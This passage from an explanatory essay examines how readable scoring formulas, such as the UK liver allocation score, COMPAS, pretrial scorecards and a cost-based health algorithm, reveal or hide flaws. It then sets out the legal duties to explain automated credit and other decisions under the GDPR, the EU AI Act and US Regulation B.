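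A patient group found this fault by reading the proposal. In 2015, three years before the launch, it told the health service that a five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger people. The service went ahead anyway, and its 2022 revision kept the limit. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than those over 60. The gap grew to 156 days under the new scheme.

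Publication did not make the score easy to use. Narayanan and colleagues report that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, asked the health service how the score worked and was repeatedly told she would not understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team. By changing the inputs, she could see the effect of age without reading the coefficients. In April 2025, seven patient organisations were still complaining in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that the weight of each variable was unclear.

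In response, Olive McGowan, the health service's chief nurse for transplants, told the BBC that the scheme has to prevent deaths on the waiting list, so it must put first those who would otherwise die. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. Both points are fair as a defence of a score based on need, but they do not explain why a score described as a measure of benefit leaves out most of the benefit to the young.

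The evidence on deaths is less clear than that defence suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. This share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% in the years since. The scheme also replaced regional allocation with national allocation, so even the years with lower shares do not show how much the formula contributed.

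The score also governs only a minority of liver transplants. At the stage where it applies, a random draw sends one liver in ten to patients with certain less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. Hospitals choose the recipients of most livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. In the first 90 months, 2,389 of 6,623 liver transplants went to named patients on the list that the score ranks, so an auditor who approved every coefficient would have examined the rule behind little more than a third of the transplants.

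### When cancer lengthened life

The fault concerning cancer was much harder to see. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculated scores for simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then recalculated them after giving the same patients liver cancer. Adding cancer made patients less likely to be offered a liver. The score predicted that, without a transplant, patients would survive about twice as long with a small tumour as with no tumour.

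The cause may be how the developers built the score. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it uses one set of equations for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, each fitted to its own group. Cancer patients on the list may have been healthier in other respects. Every coefficient in both sets could then have a sensible sign, and the absurd result would appear only when someone ran the same patient through both.

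If the non-cancer equations predict that a patient will live one year without a transplant and 4.5 years with one, the patient's score is 3.5. If the cancer equations predict two years without a transplant and 4.5 years with one for the same patient, the score falls to 2.5. The harm comes from switching between the equations, so it isn't visible in any single term.

Patient outcomes were consistent with the simulation. In the first three years of the scheme, excluding the early months of the pandemic, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score and were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. Those figures alone could not have shown why, but the simulation could, and it required only that outsiders be able to calculate the score.

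NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the equations in October 2022, which Narayanan and colleagues say corrected the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it also set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the non-cancer equations. The patient organisations were still asking in 2025 whether the cancer correction had worked.

A full review followed. In September 2025 PSC Support, a charity representing people with a rare liver disease, responded to a draft in its *NLOS*. The charity said the draft recommended a simpler score based on need, an appeals process and a public tool for calculating scores, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation.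 Rowe had helped write the 2023 criticism of the cancer predictions.

### COMPAS and its short rivals

Courts in several US states have used COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The company that sells it, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

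Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. When re-arrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. Publishing the formula would not have settled that dispute, but it would have answered simpler questions, such as how much age affects the score. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker later argued that ProPublica's model of COMPAS had probably got the effect of age wrong.

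In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid fitted a logistic regression to the same data with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions:

| Model | Correct predictions | False positives, Black defendants | False positives, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Two inputs | 66.8% | 45.6% | 25.3% |

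The comparison slightly favours the short formula, because Dressel and Farid fitted it to defendants from the county where they tested it. Even so, they found no sign that secrecy or extra inputs improved accuracy. The short formula also has almost the same gap between Black and white defendants as the secret model, although race is not one of its inputs.

The developers of CORELS, the program that finds provably optimal rule lists, produced an even more readable rule from the Broward data, with accuracy similar to that of COMPAS:

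1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Anyone reading this list can see that it predicts re-arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and for a 22-year-old with two previous offences but not for a 24-year-old with three. A judge might accept treating people differently by age but not by sex. Neither the judge nor the defendant can check COMPAS for such differences.

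### Pretrial scores that courts publish

Short public scores are also in use. The Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation developed, helps judges decide whom to release before trial. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, and the points are public. To predict whether someone will miss a court date, it adds:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 |
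| Any previous conviction | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed hearings in the past two years | 4 |
| Any missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A defendant can recompute this total in seconds and challenge a wrong entry. Someone who missed a single hearing 23 months ago can see that it will add one point fewer to the total in two months. The card does not record why the person missed the hearing, so missing it because of illness counts as much as missing it to escape.

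Each court system adopts its own policy for turning scores into recommendations, and judges can depart from those recommendations, so the points do not determine who goes free. The same total can lead to release in one county and supervision in another, so an auditor needs the local policy as well as the scorecard.

New Jersey adopted the assessment in 2017, when it also almost abolished cash bail. Its courts reported that the state's jails held about 6,000 fewer people in 2018 than in 2012, but that Black people made up 54% of the jail population in both years. Those figures reflect the whole reform, so they cannot show whether the formula itself reduced the number of people in jail or kept the racial make-up the same.

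Singh and Castillo describe RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, as a logistic regression with 43 inputs. Twenty are fixed facts, and the other 23, such as education, can change. Two cut-offs divide prisoners into low, medium and high risk. External auditors reported in 2024 that the tool missed many people who went on to reoffend and that its false positive rate differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

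### A prediction of the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and easier appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

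Race was not an input, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for automatic enrolment. Among patients whose scores were high enough, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developer had trained the score to predict medical costs. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed a problem. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The score therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were compared with white patients.

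Obermeyer's team worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. This removed 84% of the bias, measured by the extra chronic illnesses among Black patients, without adding race as an input.

A short public formula for predicting cost could have had the same fault. Every input might have looked reasonable, since past illness and treatment predict future spending. The most useful clue for a reader would have been that its output was in dollars.

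## Would a short formula satisfy the legal duty to explain a decision?

A short formula would rarely satisfy the legal duty on its own. People in the European Union have a right to an explanation they can understand, and American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. A short formula makes both easier to produce, but the lender still has to apply it to the person's own data and explain the result in words. These rules don't limit the size of a formula. Kanziga and colleagues also found no specific standard of interpretability for credit decisions in the European and African data-protection laws they discuss.

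### The refused phone contract

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person affected by certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk.

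The bureau told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. Equal weighting is about as simple as a scoring rule can be, but an Austrian court found that this explanation did not enable her to understand her score. The explanation also did not fit the facts, since the score she received indicated very good credit.

The CJEU held that the bureau had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. It ruled that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard.

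The invented lender's nine-node rule is hardly complex, so the judgment does not clearly exclude it. But the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used, and an applicant cannot learn from a bare formula which debts the lender counted. The CJEU suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For the applicant who scored 0.55, the lender could write that one fewer late payment would have led to acceptance. The lender should do this calculation for the applicant, because participants in the experiments by Lage and colleagues found questions about changed facts the hardest.

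The words "actually applied" are a problem for surrogates, which imitate a black box. The CJEU did not discuss surrogates, but a lender that used one to explain its black box would be describing a procedure it had never applied to anyone.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It can still apply to a credit bureau when another company makes the final decision. In 2023, the CJEU ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

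### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that buys a credit model. A short formula would help the bank interpret a score, but the developer must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight.

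Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a system's output, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It therefore matters most when an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply. A formula cannot show whether a credit officer followed the score, overruled it or considered something else. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

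In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review says these products include medical devices.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can already use the right in Article 86. The article belongs to a chapter that the EU did not postpone, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

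Some systems may never come under either article. For systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers operators only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that introduced a scorecard in November 2027 and never redesigned it could avoid both duties, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

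A learned formula can fall under the Act even if it is short. The Act's preamble excludes software whose rules are defined only by people, but here a program finds the rule from data. The 2026 amendment also lists symbolic AI and machine learning on structured data among the types of system that outside assessors may examine.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. This requirement is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation as saying that failure to reach a qualifying score is an insufficient reason. Giving "You scored 0.55 and our limit is 0.5" as the reason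 would therefore break the rule, even if the applicant could check the calculation.

Sending an applicant the formula would not satisfy the duty to explain, because the formula lists every factor without identifying the principal ones for that applicant. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to credit risk. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

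In one respect, American applicants are entitled to less than CK was, because a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. Stating "length of residence" is enough, so an applicant may learn which factors mattered without learning what would have changed the decision.

If the formula includes a credit bureau's score, the lender cannot meet the duty to explain just by passing on the bureau's list of factors that lowered the score. The commentary treats that list as a separate disclosure under another law.

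### Working out the reasons for one refusal

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a scorecard on which more points are better, and accepts anyone with at least 50:

- Debt: 40 points, minus 5 for each full 10% of annual income owed, with a minimum of zero
- Late payments: 30 points, minus 6 for each one, with a minimum of zero
- Time in current job: 3 points for each full year, up to 15

An applicant owes 40% of a year's income, has three late payments and has been in the same job for two years. The total is 20 + 12 + 6 = 38, so the lender refuses.

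The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The averages here are invented:

| Factor | Applicant | People who just passed | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
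| Debt | 20 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 12 |
| Late payments | 12 | 20 | 8 | 21 | 9 |
| Time in job | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 52 | 14 | 63 | 25 |

For the same applicant and scorecard, a lender that gives two reasons would cite late payments and time in job under the first method, but debt and late payments under the second. Debt is the main reason under the second method and the least important under the first, which compares the applicant with people who just pass. Those people tend to have heavy debts too, so this applicant's debt does not stand out.

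Neither method shows what would have reversed the decision. The applicant needed 12 more points. Owing less than 20% of a year's income would have added 15, and two fewer late payments exactly 12. More time in the job could have added at most 9. The first letter therefore names a factor that could not have changed the result on its own, and leaves out debt, which the applicant may be able to reduce.

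Listing all three factors would avoid the omission. Their order would still depend on the method, and the commentary allows either one, or any other that gives substantially similar results. An auditor cannot reproduce the letter from the scorecard and the application alone, because both methods also use the averages, which can change as different people apply even if the points stay the same.

### Formulas that do not split into factors

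The shortfall method works because each factor on the card has its own points. In the lender's original formula, debt and income share one term, debt / income. Take an applicant with a debt of 14,000 and an income of 40,000, and compare them with someone who owes 10,000 and earns 56,000. The ratio falls from 0.35 to about 0.18, but the share due to each input depends on which one changes first:

| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of income |
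|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Income first | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The lender can avoid this choice by giving "debt in relation to income" as a single reason. Giving a single reason is harder when a formula nests several inputs inside a logarithm or a power. A longer scorecard could therefore be easier to use for this duty than a shorter free-form expression.

A readable scorecard can also give the wrong reasons for a decision if something else adjusts its score. Suppose the logistic regression in Kanziga and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.30 and the boosted-tree correction adds 0.20, which is 40% of the total. The researchers class a prediction as driven by machine learning when the correction's share exceeds 30%, and say the regression's weights are then not enough to explain it. A lender that took its reasons from those weights alone could name factors that did not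 decide the case.

The problem affected some groups more than others. In the East African survey data, rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to get such a prediction, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than people with more schooling. Gender made almost no difference. The model predicted who had a bank account, so actual lending might show a different pattern.

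### The CFPB's current position

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 but noted that this was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that they included a circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists another circular, on the use of sample forms. In it, the CFPB had warned lenders against choosing reasons from a checklist that were not the real reasons for their decision.

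Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal the regulation. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a new Circular 2026-03 that restates this requirement for lenders using complex algorithms. But its number and subject are close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the article may describe the old circular by mistake.

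A more substantial change took effect on 21 July 2026, when a new CFPB rule ended liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The rule gives lenders less legal reason to measure refusal rates by group, which a formula alone does not show. A lawsuit seeks to overturn the rule.

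### Bank reviewers and doctors

Some rules require a professional to understand the model, regardless of what the customer or patient learns. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk that asked banks to have objective, informed people challenge their models. To validate a model, banks were to check whether it was conceptually sound, continue to monitor it, and compare its predictions with outcomes. A short formula helps most with checking conceptual soundness, while the other two tasks depend on data.

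US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration issues guidance on how it applies this condition. A doctor can review a short scorecard more easily than a black-box model, but would also need to know where the points came from and how the scorecard had performed on patients.

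The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a developer could not qualify by using a neural network to analyse a scan and then feeding its findings into a five-node formula.

### What applicants, supervisors and courts need

These duties serve people who need different things from the same formula:

| Who | What they need to find out | What they need besides the formula |
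|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why the decision went against them and how to challenge it | Their own data and the main reasons in plain words |
| Supervisor | Whether the rule is sound and lawful for everyone | Documentation, test results and outcomes |
| Court | Whether the company's account of this decision is true | The recorded inputs and proof that the company used this formula |

Regulators can obtain far more information about a system than an applicant can. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. The AI Act will also require developers to give authorities enough documentation to assess whether a high-risk system complies.

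Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain. In CK's case, the CJEU held that a company must give the authority or court any information it considers secret. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. So a judge could read the whole formula while the applicant received only an explanation.

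The Austrian court's expert wanted CK herself to receive the formula, the data that went into it, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The CJEU did not make these disclosures a general requirement. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the bureau had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could have used those scores to check whether the bureau had really used the rule it described.
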